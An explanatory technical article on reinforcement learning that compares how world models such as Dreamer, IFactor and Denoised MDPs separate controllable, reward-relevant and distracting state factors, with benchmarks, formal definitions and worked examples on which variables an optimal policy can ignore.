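# Separating controllable, reward-relevant and distracting factors in reinforcement-learning state

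## Why does irrelevant detail in observations harm a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Many such agents, including robots, perceive the world through a camera, and much of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task, such as shadows, passers-by or a screen in the corner. An agent that keeps all this detail may need a larger model and can fail when its surroundings change. One approach therefore sorts the hidden factors behind an image by whether the agent's actions influence them and whether they influence reward, then discards the groups the agent doesn't need.

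### A robot arm in front of a television

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, built a simulated scene that combines most of the difficulties. A robot arm stands at a desk with a green button and some loose blocks, and a large television behind the desk plays ordinary video. Pressing the button turns on a small lamp and shifts the television picture towards green. The reward grows as the arm nears the button, as it pushes the button down, and as the picture gets greener. Meanwhile, the room lights flicker and the camera shakes.

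The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the television scene, the full state includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the button, the blocks, the current point in the film, the brightness of the lamps and the position of the camera.

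The agent receives an image instead of that list, and a single image does not show how fast a joint is turning. This makes the task a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must use the whole history of observations and actions in place of the state. An encoder is a learned function that compresses this history into a latent state, a fairly short vector that estimates the hidden variables. A world model predicts the next latent state, and usually the reward, from the current latent state and an action, so the agent can practise in the model instead of on the real robot.

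A state abstraction goes further and treats different states as the same. It could merge two moments in which the arm and button are the same but the film frame differs. Green in the film itself adds a little to the reward, but pressing the button is the right action whichever frame is showing.

In a causal graph of the scene, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. Arrows run from the motor command to the arm, from the arm to the button, from the button to the hue of the picture, and from the hue to the reward. The arm can also push the blocks, but no arrow leads from the blocks to the reward, and none leads from any action to the film. But all these variables have arrows into the image, which is the encoder's only input.

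### Why a reconstruction loss favours the television

Many world models learn by redrawing what the camera saw. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the standard example. Its training maximises, on average over recorded experience,

$$\sum_t \Big[\ln q(o_t \mid s_t) + \ln q(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

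Here $\ln q(o_t \mid s_t)$ is high when a decoder can reconstruct the image $o_t$ from the latent state $s_t$, and $\ln q(r_t \mid s_t)$ is high when the latent state predicts the reward. The KL term, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, penalises whatever the transition model did not predict from the previous latent state and action alone.

The image term dominates the sum because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is one number. The image term is typically a squared error over all pixels, so a pixel of the film counts as much as a pixel of the button. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) explain in *StarWM* that the size of the gradients, the signals that adjust the network, depends on the area an object covers, regardless of its importance for the dynamics. *TaskSense* (2026) adds that the content relevant to the task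 often fills only a small part of the picture. Motion increases the imbalance, because a decoder soon learns to draw a desk that never changes, and most of the remaining error then comes from the television.

Training also pushes Dreamer's latent state to carry irrelevant detail forward in time. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces this to Dreamer's assumption that the present image is independent of all earlier images once the latent state is known. Anything from the past that helps to predict pixels must therefore pass through the latent state, including the fact that a car was just entering the film from the left.

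Dropping the image-reconstruction term avoids capturing irrelevant detail, but learning from reward alone can leave out information the agent needs to act. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the pose of the whole body.

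To see what a trained model keeps, Zhang and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, on images of a geometric shape over randomly chosen video frames. The shape covered roughly 2 to 20 per cent of the picture. The agent's actions changed the shape, its size and its colour, while its position jumped at random. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read each attribute from the model's latent state. The probes identified the shape in 69 per cent of cases right after encoding, but in only 29 per cent after 15 steps of imagined prediction, where chance is 25 per cent. Yet the latent state recorded the position almost exactly, though it was useless to the agent. The damage was selective, since colour could still be read with over 99 per cent accuracy.

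It is less clear how much of the harm comes from reconstruction itself. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, set up a small linear system with four signal variables and four "noisy TV" variables, mixed into 20 observed numbers. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, with room for only four numbers in its code. As the TV variables grew stronger, the code became useless for recovering the signal, worse even than random projections. Principal component analysis, which orders directions in the data by their variance, showed that the signal had moved from the first four components to the next four. A wider code, with a learned gate that picked out the predictable components, did as well as or better than a method without reconstruction. So in this toy system, the autoencoder failed because it kept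 the strongest variation and had no room left for the signal. Camera images are far from linear, and for them the evidence against pixel decoders is more direct. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaced Dreamer's decoder with a contrastive objective, which trains the model to pick out features of the true future image. In small-scale experiments, the modified model matched Dreamer on plain scenes and clearly beat it when the scenes included distractors or natural video.

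### The capacity experiment of 2021

A 2021 experiment with the original Dreamer illustrated the problem clearly. Fu and colleagues trained it on Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, using world models of half, one and two times the normal size of about 10 million parameters. They ran each model with a plain background and with a visually complex one, in which video replaced 83 per cent of the pixels.

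Fu and colleagues compared models of three sizes on the same cheetah task with plain and complex backgrounds. With the plain background, even the smallest model coped, and size barely mattered. With the complex background, all three did much worse, and the return (the total reward of an episode) rose with every increase in size. In the same work's transfer tests, Dreamer averaged 876 out of a possible 1000 with the plain background and 326 with driving videos behind the cheetah. They concluded that the background was taking up the models' capacity, and proposed Task Informed Abstractions, which adds a second model to capture it.

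Their inference is reasonable but indirect, since a return does not show what a latent state contains. Freed and colleagues later examined the contents of latent states by training DreamerV3 on robot tasks set in front of real indoor scenes. Going from 0.7 to 10.5 million learned parameters raised the mean return from 434 to 607 for lifting a cube, and from 105 to 851 for turning a tap. They then took latent states from the larger model and found their nearest neighbours in other episodes. About 41 per cent of the neighbours shared the same room, compared with about 1 per cent expected from an encoder that ignored the room. Their own method, which has no pixel decoder and 3.3 million parameters, scored 6 to 8 per cent, with returns not significantly different from the larger DreamerV3's. The pattern of 2021 thus persists in a newer model, though increasing the model's size can evidently compensate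 for it. The comparison has no plain-background control, so the gain from size need not all be due to the scenery.

Irrelevant detail also harms an agent after training. When Fu and colleagues took the Dreamer agent that had scored 876 on the plain background and put a video behind the cheetah, its return fell to 21. The agent failed because its training had given it no reason to learn that backgrounds can change, not because it had wasted capacity on modelling the video.

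### Four kinds of distractor

Suppose the television shows only static, with each frame generated independently. A model can then do no better than predict the average frame. Static was the mildest distraction in Fu and colleagues' results, and Dreamer still scored 755 on Cheetah Run. This is probably because white noise has no compact description, so storing a few numbers about it hardly lowers the pixel error. Natural pictures in random order are worse, because a short code such as "road, trees, grey sky" does lower the error, even though it is out of date one step later. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DreamerV3 scored 213 on Cheetah Run with randomly ordered video frames, compared with 895 with a clean background.

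In the same tests, a film played in order brought DreamerV3 down to 73, even with three times as much training. Random frames were easier than the film in four of the six tasks and harder in the other two. The film poses its own difficulty because it is correlated over time and therefore predictable. As Wang and colleagues point out, a method that drops reconstruction and keeps only information that helps to forecast the future can still retain people walking about in the background. *Segment to Focus* (2026) examines a model that infers actions from video, and notes that such a model has no means of identifying the film as exogenous, that is, beyond the agent's influence. The model reproduced the distracting film, the camera shake and the changing colours almost to the pixel.

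Camera movement changes how both the arm and the television appear in the image. A method that divides the image into relevant and irrelevant regions can mask out a film playing on the television, but Wang and colleagues observe that no such mask can represent a shaking camera. The encoder also has to account for the camera's position to work out where the arm is, and should then discard that position because the right action does not depend on it.

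Spurious features cause a different problem. Suppose a skilled operator recorded some of the training data with football on a background television, and a beginner recorded the rest with the news on. Football then correlates with high reward, although neither directly causes the other. Training an encoder to predict reward normally helps it discard an irrelevant film, but here it encourages the encoder to keep the football. This mistake may be impossible to detect from those recordings alone, and it shows up when the channel changes.

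This differs from a background that actually affects the reward. In the television scene, the film's colours enter the reward directly, and that link will last, though the agent can't control the film. The colours' effect on the reward disrupts learning considerably. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on the simulator's state variables, without a camera, and it failed to learn until they gave it a reward independent of the television's content.

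### The test environments

Most experiments start from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies (a cheetah, a walker, a pole on a cart, a two-jointed arm called Reacher) with standard tasks. The score is the return over one episode, with a maximum of 1000.

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) keeps the physics of six of these tasks and adds three disturbances: video backgrounds, random colours on all bodies, and a moving camera. The disturbances change only between episodes in the static mode and smoothly from frame to frame in the dynamic mode. A scale from 0 to 1 sets their strength. The "easy" benchmark uses four videos and a strength of 0.1 for colour and camera, which lets the camera swing by up to 9 degrees. The "medium" benchmark doubles all of these values.

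An agent that moves blindly still collects some reward on this suite, so Stone and colleagues measured a "blind" baseline by turning the camera backwards. On the dynamic medium benchmark, the best methods of 2021 averaged about 100 and barely beat this baseline. The disturbances also compound. In the easy dynamic setting, one method kept 80, 97 and 87 per cent of its clean score when camera, colour and background changes were applied separately. Multiplying these figures gives 68 per cent, but the method kept only 42 per cent under all three changes at once. The suite draws its disturbances at random, independently of the reward, so success on it gives little evidence that a method resists spurious features.

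Wang and colleagues made their own variants of Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy. One puts greyscale natural video behind the body. Another adds sensor noise by letting the brightness of a patch of the video shift a reading that feeds the reward, such as the cheetah's speed, so part of the return depends on the video. A third adds camera jitter by sliding the whole image along a smooth random path, which is simpler than the moving viewpoint of the Distracting Control Suite. Scores are again episode returns, usually averaged over the three tasks.

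The television scene is a modified version of RoboDesk, a simulated desk for robot manipulation. Wang and colleagues added the television, neighbouring desks, flickering lights, a shaking camera and a drifting error in the button's sensor. The return combines closeness to the button, pressing it, and the greenness of the screen, so it can be used to compare methods on this task but is not on the same scale as Control Suite returns.

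Realistic ManiSkill replaces the bare surroundings of simulated robot tasks with scans of real interiors. In the version that Freed and colleagues used, the arm lifts a cube or turns a tap, and each episode has a fixed background drawn from 88 scenes. The score is the mean episode return after 100,000 training steps. Because the background doesn't move, the environment tests whether a model wastes capacity on representing it, but provides little evidence of how the model handles video backgrounds or camera shake.

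## How can state variables be sorted by their links to actions and reward?

State variables can be sorted into four categories by whether the agent's actions influence them and whether they influence reward. Wang and colleagues illustrate the categories with a person who wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. The person can move the curtain, which changes how much light comes in. Opening the curtain also frightens a bird outside, but the bird doesn't affect the light. The person can't control the weather, but it affects the light. A distant jet plane has no connection to either the person or the light.

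*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses driving as its example. Its method, IFactor, extends Dreamer with a separate set of latent variables for each of the four groups. The table below compares both examples with the television scene, using Wang and colleagues' classification of the scene's contents.

| | Sunlight | Driving | Television scene |
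|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | curtain | own car's speed, position and direction | robot arm, green button, green hue of the picture |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | bird | music, ornaments in the car | loose blocks, handle on the desk |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | weather | surrounding vehicles, weather | content of the film, error in the button's sensor |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | plane | distant scenery | flickering lights, shaking camera |

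Some of these placements are debatable. Wang and colleagues also list the small desk lamp as reward-relevant, although their reward has no term for it. The agent turns on the lamp by pressing the button, so the lamp's state correlates with reward but doesn't cause it, much like the bird and the curtain. The surrounding vehicles are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues put them in an uncontrollable group, but also point out that other drivers must yield or block when someone cuts in. Whether this grouping is right depends on what "controllable" means.

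### IFactor's definitions

IFactor's causal graph has a node for each variable at each time step. Arrows between latent variables run only from one step to the next. A variable $s_{i,t}$ is controllable if an arrow runs to it from the previous action, $a_{t-1}$. It is reward-relevant if a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forwards, leads from it to present or future reward. These two properties sort the variables into four groups, $s^{ar}$, $s^{\bar a r}$, $s^{a\bar r}$ and $s^{\bar a\bar r}$, where $a$ means "controllable", $r$ means "reward-relevant" and a bar means "not".

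The two questions thus get different treatment. A link to reward may pass through any number of other variables, but a link from the action must be a single arrow. The transition rules show the consequence:

$$p(s^{ar}_t \mid s^r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad p(s^{\bar a r}_t \mid s^r_{t-1}), \quad p(s^{a\bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad p(s^{\bar a\bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

Here $s^r$ stands for both reward-relevant groups together, and $s$ for all four. The rule for $s^{\bar a r}$, which covers the surrounding vehicles, includes the previous $s^r$ but not the action. Since $s^r$ contains the position of the agent's own car, other drivers can react to the agent one step late. Reward-irrelevant variables never appear in the rules for reward-relevant ones, because an arrow from the music to the car's speed, for example, would give the music a path to reward.

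### From arrows to statistics

Recorded data do not directly show the arrows between variables, so Liu and colleagues replace the arrows with statements about conditional independence. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if knowing $X$ does not improve a prediction of $Y$ once $Z$ is known. Let $R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$ be the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards.

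Proposition 1 covers reward. A variable belongs to $s^r_t$ if and only if

$$s_{i,t} \not\perp R_t \mid a_{t-1}, a_t, s^r_{t-1}.$$

Proposition 2 covers action. A variable is controllable if and only if

$$s_{i,t} \not\perp a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}.$$

Drivers brake more often in the rain, so rain and braking correlate in any recording. Conditioning on the previous state, as in Proposition 2, removes this correlation by comparing only moments with the same preceding state, including the same rain.

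Proposition 3 combines the two tests, so that each group corresponds to one pair of results:

| Group | Given $a_{t-1}, a_t, s^r_{t-1}$ | Given $s_{t-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s^{ar}$ | depends on $R_t$ | depends on $a_{t-1}$ |
| $s^{\bar a r}$ | depends on $R_t$ | independent of $a_{t-1}$ |
| $s^{a\bar r}$ | independent of $R_t$ | depends on $a_{t-1}$ |
| $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ | independent of $R_t$ | independent of $a_{t-1}$ |

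All three propositions assume the Markov condition and faithfulness, which relate the graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent given the known variables if these block every path between them. A known variable blocks a path when it is a link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours. A common effect of its neighbours blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something it causes, is known. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from blocked paths rather than numerical coincidence.

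The proof of Proposition 1 uses both the Markov condition and faithfulness. If a variable has a directed path to reward, conditioning on the previous state and the two actions does not block that path. The variable and $R_t$ could then be independent only by coincidence, which faithfulness rules out. If the variable has no such path, conditioning on the previous state and the actions blocks every other connection, so the Markov condition makes it independent of $R_t$. The proof also shows that conditioning on only the reward-relevant part of the previous state is enough for the test. Liu and colleagues conclude that $s^r$ is the smallest set of variables sufficient for learning a policy. "Smallest" seems too strong, since the weather in the sunlight example passes the test by changing the return, yet a policy can ignore it because opening the curtain is best in any weather.

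Faithfulness is easy to violate. For example, if a factor adds 9 points of reward now and removes 10 points one step later, and the discount is 0.9, the two effects on $R_t$ cancel exactly. The test in Proposition 1 then does not detect the factor.

Determinism is a more common problem. If the car's new speed follows exactly from the previous state and action, it is constant once those are known. A constant is independent of everything, so Proposition 1 would class the speed as irrelevant to reward. Proposition 2 fails in the same way if the driver always takes the same action in a given state, because the action is then constant once the state is known, and nothing looks controllable. The tests therefore need some randomness both in the world and in the driver's behaviour. The driver must also not react to things that are irrelevant to reward. If loud music makes the driver speed up, the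 music gains a path to reward through the driver's later actions. In IFactor's graph, only reward-relevant variables have arrows into the action.

One of IFactor's own results looks like a case of broken faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trained it on the television scene, then varied one group of latent variables at a time to see how the redrawn image changed. The greenness of the screen appeared in the controllable but reward-irrelevant group, even though greenness is part of the reward. They explain that greenness is independent of reward given that the arm is pressing the button, and they consider this consistent with their definition. The result is consistent with the statistical test but contradicts the graph, in which an arrow runs from the hue to the reward. Wang and colleagues accordingly list the hue as reward-relevant. IFactor turns the dependences into terms of a training objective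 rather than running the tests literally, so we can't tell from this result exactly where the mismatch arose.

### A graph with five variables

A small version of the driving example shows how the definitions work. The agent controls the pedals and the volume knob, and the state has five variables:

- The agent's own car depends on the pedals, on its own previous speed and position, and on the rain, which makes the road slippery.
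- A neighbouring car depends on its own previous position and on the agent's car, because its driver reacts.
- The rain depends only on earlier rain.
- The music depends on the knob and on its own previous volume.
- A train on the horizon depends only on where it was before.

The reward goes up with the agent's progress and down sharply in a collision, so arrows run to it from both cars.

The agent's own car has a direct arrow from the pedals and an arrow to the reward, so it belongs to $s^{ar}$. The rain has no arrow from the action or to the reward, but a path leads from it through the agent's car to the reward, so it belongs to $s^{\bar a r}$. The music belongs to $s^{a\bar r}$ and the train to $s^{\bar a\bar r}$.

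The agent's actions affect the neighbouring car only after a delay. Braking at time $t-1$ changes the agent's speed at time $t$, and the other driver reacts at $t+1$. Given the whole state at $t-1$, knowing that the agent braked does not improve a forecast of the neighbour's position at $t$. The neighbour is therefore uncontrollable under Proposition 2, and because a collision reduces reward, it belongs with the rain in $s^{\bar a r}$.

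### Several meanings of "controllable"

The single-arrow rule leads to some odd labels. Liu and colleagues tested IFactor on Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. They added a second Cartpole that the agent could not move and a green light that it could change but that did not affect reward. IFactor separated all of these correctly by its own definition, but it labelled the cart's position controllable and the pole's angle uncontrollable, even though the agent's task is to balance the pole. Liu and colleagues explain that the push acts on the cart in the current step and on the pole in the next.

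The label also depends on the frame rate. If the camera recorded only every second frame, the push would reach the pole within a single step, and the pole would become controllable without any change in the physics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their assumption that latent variables never influence each other within a step, which fails when the recording is much slower than the causal processes it captures. The bird at the window is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues call it controllable, but under IFactor's rule it is uncontrollable if it takes off one step after the curtain moves.

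Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, remove the dependence on frame rate by allowing any delay. They define the agent's "sphere of influence" over observed quantities $o^{(i)}$. A quantity belongs to it if, for some component $j$ of the action, some value $u$ and some delay $h \ge 1$,

$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h} \mid \mathrm{do}(a^{(j)}_t = u)\big) \ne P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big).$$

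The symbol $\mathrm{do}(a = u)$ means that an experimenter sets the action to $u$, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan equate this condition with the existence of a directed path of any length from the action, which again requires faithfulness. By this definition, the agent influences the neighbouring car, the pole and the bird.

The "do" matters because actions can correlate with things they do not affect. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan construct a case in which a hidden cause drives both the action and a distractor. An unrecorded rush hour, for example, could make the driver brake more and also fill the pavement with pedestrians. Suppose the hidden cause has variance 1, and the action and the distractor each equal it plus noise of variance 0.01. Suppose also that the variable the agent controls equals the action plus noise of variance 4. The action correlates at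 0.99 with the distractor and only 0.45 with the controlled variable. Proposition 2 would correctly distinguish the two variables if the state included the hidden cause, but not otherwise.

A different tradition starts from the opposite end and defines what the agent doesn't influence. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into $x$ and $e$ and call $x$ exogenous if

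$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\, P(e' \mid x, e, a).$$

The exogenous part of the state, $x$, is the part whose next value depends only on its current value. IFactor classes the neighbouring car as uncontrollable, but the car is not exogenous because its next position depends on the agent's car. Exogenous variables can still influence the rest of the state, $e$. Rain, for example, is exogenous and makes the road slippery. In the mobile phone network example given with the definition, the exogenous part includes the number, location and behaviour of customers, which heavily affect performance.

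Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, cut the influence in both directions. Their exogenous block MDP (Ex-BMDP) has an endogenous state $s$ and an exogenous state $\xi$ that start independently and then obey

$$T(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\, T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

It also assumes that each observation reveals both parts. The paper's example is an agent walking past a pond, with its position as $s$ and the ducks, ripples and changing light as $\xi$. A duck that swims away from the walker would violate the definition, because the agent would then be affecting $\xi$. Rain that makes roads slippery affects how the agent moves, so an Ex-BMDP has to include the rain in $s$.

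Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, note that the Ex-BMDP is stricter than the 2018 definition. They call $s$ the "control-endogenous" state, which covers both what the agent can control and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. This name is more accurate than "controllable", since an agent may have no power over an obstacle. In their traffic example, cars on the far side of a divided freeway are exogenous because they can never interact with the agent. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world model that plans towards a goal image without using rewards, has a similar split. Its uncontrollable part evolves entirely separately from the controllable part, and planning uses only the controllable part.

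Denoised MDPs belong with these two-way definitions. Wang and colleagues say that a variable should not be ignored just because actions do not affect it, and give the example of wind in sailing. They divide the state into three parts: $x$, which follows $p(x' \mid x, a)$; $y$, which follows $p(y' \mid y)$; and $z$, which may depend on everything but influences only itself. The reward is the sum $r_x + r_y$, so $y$, unlike the ducks on the pond, may contribute reward of its own. The weather in the sunlight example can go into $y$ if its contribution to the reward simply adds to the curtain's. The wind in sailing and the rain on the road must go into $x$, because both change the effects of the agent's actions.

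Here is how the five variables fare under each definition:

| Variable | Controllable in IFactor | In the sphere of influence | Exogenous, one-way (2018) | Exogenous in an Ex-BMDP | Part of a Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own car | yes | yes | no | no | $x$ |
| Neighbouring car | no | yes | no | no | $x$ |
| Rain | no | no | yes | no | $x$ |
| Music | yes | yes | no | no | $z$ |
| Train | no | no | yes | yes | $y$ or $z$ |

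This helps explain a disagreement between the two main works. Liu and colleagues say their findings challenge the conclusion of Denoised MDPs that a policy needs only controllable, reward-relevant variables. They give surrounding vehicles and the weather as examples of what such a policy would miss. In this graph, however, a Denoised MDP would keep both the neighbouring car and the rain in $x$. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "controllable", and the rest is about rewards that do not split into a sum.

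More recent work has not settled on one meaning of "controllable". *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds IFactor's four groups to a large pretrained video model. Four small networks re-encode each frame, and only the two for the controllable groups receive the last action as an input. A reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. But all four networks see the whole frame, which already shows the result of the action, and neither of the two training losses penalises an "uncontrollable" group for recording the robot's arm. The label therefore describes what each group is meant to contain, which is weaker than a causal definition.

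### What each method aims to keep

Wang and colleagues used the four groups to compare earlier methods. A reconstruction model such as Dreamer has to keep everything that appears in the image. Exact bisimulation merges states that have the same rewards and the same transitions between sets of merged states, so it drops the bird and the plane but keeps the weather. Wang and colleagues note that the versions that can be learned in practice generally don't guarantee this. Task Informed Abstractions keeps both reward-relevant groups, and whether it removes the other two depends on how they enter the image.

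Denoised MDPs come in two forms. The simpler one has no $z$, so $x$ holds everything controllable, including the music. Wang and colleagues used this form in their main experiments because the fuller one took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. IFactor models all four groups but gives its policy only $s^r$.

Inverse dynamics models predict an action from the observations before and after it. Their training objective doesn't use reward, so it doesn't separate controllable variables that affect reward, such as a car's steering, from those that don't, such as its music. Efroni and colleagues show that one-step models can lose controllable information. Multi-step models aim to keep the whole endogenous state of an Ex-BMDP.

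The table shows what each method is meant to keep for choosing actions. Each row uses that method's own sense of "controllable", so rain on a slippery road is uncontrollable in IFactor's row but part of the controllable state in the rows for Denoised MDPs and inverse dynamics.

| Method | Controllable, reward-relevant | Controllable, reward-irrelevant | Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant |
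|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bisimulation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Task Informed Abstractions | yes | depends on the image | yes | depends on the image |
| Denoised MDP without $z$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Denoised MDP with $z$ | yes | no | no | no |
| IFactor | yes | no | yes | no |
| One-step inverse dynamics | in part | in part | no | no |
| Multi-step inverse dynamics | yes | yes | no | no |

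## Which variables can be dropped without losing the best policy?

An agent can safely drop a variable if the best action never depends on it. Knowing whether the agent controls the variable, or whether the variable affects reward, isn't enough to determine this. For example, neither a sailor nor a person opening a curtain controls the weather, but only the sailor needs to track it. A variable such as the content of a film can change the reward at every step and still be useless for choosing actions. Wang and colleagues give conditions under which such a variable can be dropped.

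### When a variable only adds to the reward

In a Denoised MDP without $z$, the parts $x$ and $y$ evolve separately, only $x$ responds to actions, and the reward is $r_x(x) + r_y(y)$. The value of a policy $\pi$, meaning its expected discounted reward, splits into two sums:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_x(x_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_y(y_t)\Big].$$

The second expectation does not depend on $\pi$, because the next $y$ depends only on the current $y$. If the film on the television adds 30 points on average, it adds 30 points under every policy. Two policies that earn 50 and 40 points through $x$ therefore total 80 and 70, and the first is still better by 10.

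This shows that $y$ can't change the ranking of policies. A policy that looks at $y$ also can't beat every policy that ignores it, because once $x$ and the action are known, neither the next $x$ nor $r_x$ depends on $y$. A policy can therefore use $y$ only as a source of random numbers, and in any MDP, some policy that looks only at the current state does at least as well as every policy that also uses random numbers. Since $x$ is an MDP in its own right, its best policy is the best policy for the whole problem.

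The fuller version of the method also drops $z$, and there the argument is even simpler, since $z$ never reaches the reward or $x$.

Wang and colleagues limit the claim to agents that maximise expected return. Agents with other goals may need to know $y$. Suppose an agent must finish with at least 100 points and gains nothing from points beyond that. It should take more risks when the film has contributed few points, so it needs to know $y$.

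Wang and colleagues' own tests meet the additive condition only roughly. In the sensor-noise variant, the video's brightness shifts a reading such as the cheetah's speed, and the simulator converts that reading to reward with a mostly piecewise linear function. Within one linear piece, the noise has a purely additive effect on the reward. But if the reward stops rising above a certain speed, a bright patch can push the reading past that point, and running faster then earns no extra reward. Wang and colleagues consider the additive model usually good enough if the readings are not extreme.

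### A traffic light

A traffic light violates the additive condition. Suppose the light at each junction is green or red with probability 0.5 each, independently of the past. The reward is 1 for going on green, −10 for going on red, and 0 for waiting.

An agent that can't see the light earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5$ on average when it goes. If it goes with probability $p$, it earns $-4.5p$ on average, so its best policy is to always wait, which earns 0. An agent that sees the light goes on green and waits on red, which earns an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ per decision.

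Like the film, the light changes by itself and doesn't move the car, so the only difference is in the reward. Going instead of waiting gains 1 on green and loses 10 on red. If the light only added a term to the reward, the gain would be the same under both colours, so no choice of $r_x$ and $r_y$ can reproduce this reward with the car in $x$ and the light in $y$. Wang and colleagues name traffic lights as an uncontrollable factor that an agent shouldn't ignore, and their structure can represent this reward only if the light goes into $x$. The same holds for the randomly placed ball in the Reacher task, where the reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball.

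Additivity is sufficient but not necessary. The light that enters a room is roughly how far the curtain is open times how bright the day is. Suppose the brightness is 0.1 on a dull day and 1 on a sunny one, and the two are equally likely. Opening the curtain then gains either 0.1 or 1 depending on the weather, so the reward is not additive. Opening is still right on both days, so the person can ignore the weather, as Wang and colleagues say. Now suppose getting up to open the curtain reduces the reward by 0.3. Opening then gains 0.7 on a sunny day and loses 0.2 on a dull one. The person now needs to check the weather, because opening the curtain only on sunny days averages 0.35, while always opening it averages 0.25.

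So a factor may change how much each action earns without mattering to the policy. It matters once it changes which action is best.

### Is the set of all reward-relevant variables minimal?

Liu and colleagues argue that a policy has to consider every state variable that influences reward, directly or indirectly, whether or not the agent controls it. This is plainly a correct objection to the rule "keep only what you control", as the traffic light shows. But Denoised MDPs follow that rule only in the summary of the method. Their structure puts both the wind in sailing and the traffic light into $x$.

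The two methods differ over the film. Suppose the film adds either 0 or 1 to the reward at each step, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. It then meets IFactor's criterion for reward-relevance, because seeing the current frame shifts the prediction of the future reward $R_t$ up or down by half a point. It therefore belongs to $s^r$, which Liu and colleagues call a minimal subset sufficient for policy learning. By the additive argument, however, the best policy doesn't need the film, so $s^r$ is larger than necessary.

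The table compares what each method's definitions require it to keep with what the best policy needs, for five things outside the agent's control.

| Uncontrollable factor | What it does | Needed by the best policy | In $x$ of a Denoised MDP | In $s^r$ of IFactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant plane | nothing | no | no | no |
| Film on the television | adds to reward | no | no | yes |
| Weather, when opening the curtain is free | scales the reward | no | yes | yes |
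| Traffic light | decides which action pays | yes | yes | yes |
| Wind in sailing | changes the effect of actions | yes | yes | yes |

Denoised MDPs can also keep too many variables, as the weather row shows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this also happens when an independent process drives both the useful part of the state and a distractor. Suppose the wind moves both the agent's boat and a flag, and the flag adds to the reward. The wind must be in $x$. The flag can't be in $y$ because the wind influences it, and it can't be in $z$ because it affects the reward, so it ends up in $x$ too, although the boat and the wind would be enough.

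"Minimal" is easier to defend if the set has to predict how much reward is coming, and not only to choose actions. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, separate the two requirements. A representation is $\pi^*$-sufficient if it only merges states in which the best policy acts the same way. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if it only merges states in which every action has the same value $Q^*(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The second condition implies the first, but not the other way round. With an additive reward,

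$$Q^*(x, y, a) = Q^*_x(x, a) + V_y(y),$$

where $V_y$ is the expected discounted reward still to come from $y$. Two moments with the same $x$ and different films call for the same action but have different values. So $x$ is $\pi^*$-sufficient for the full reward without being $Q^*$-sufficient, and the film is needed only for the second.

The distinction affects what an agent can learn. Rakelly and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an agent can have a representation able to express the best policy and still fail to learn that policy from it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, is guaranteed to converge to the best policy if the representation is $Q^*$-sufficient. Denoised MDPs avoid this problem by training the policy on the model's estimate of $r_x$ instead of the full reward. For $r_x$ alone, $x$ is also sufficient in the stricter sense.

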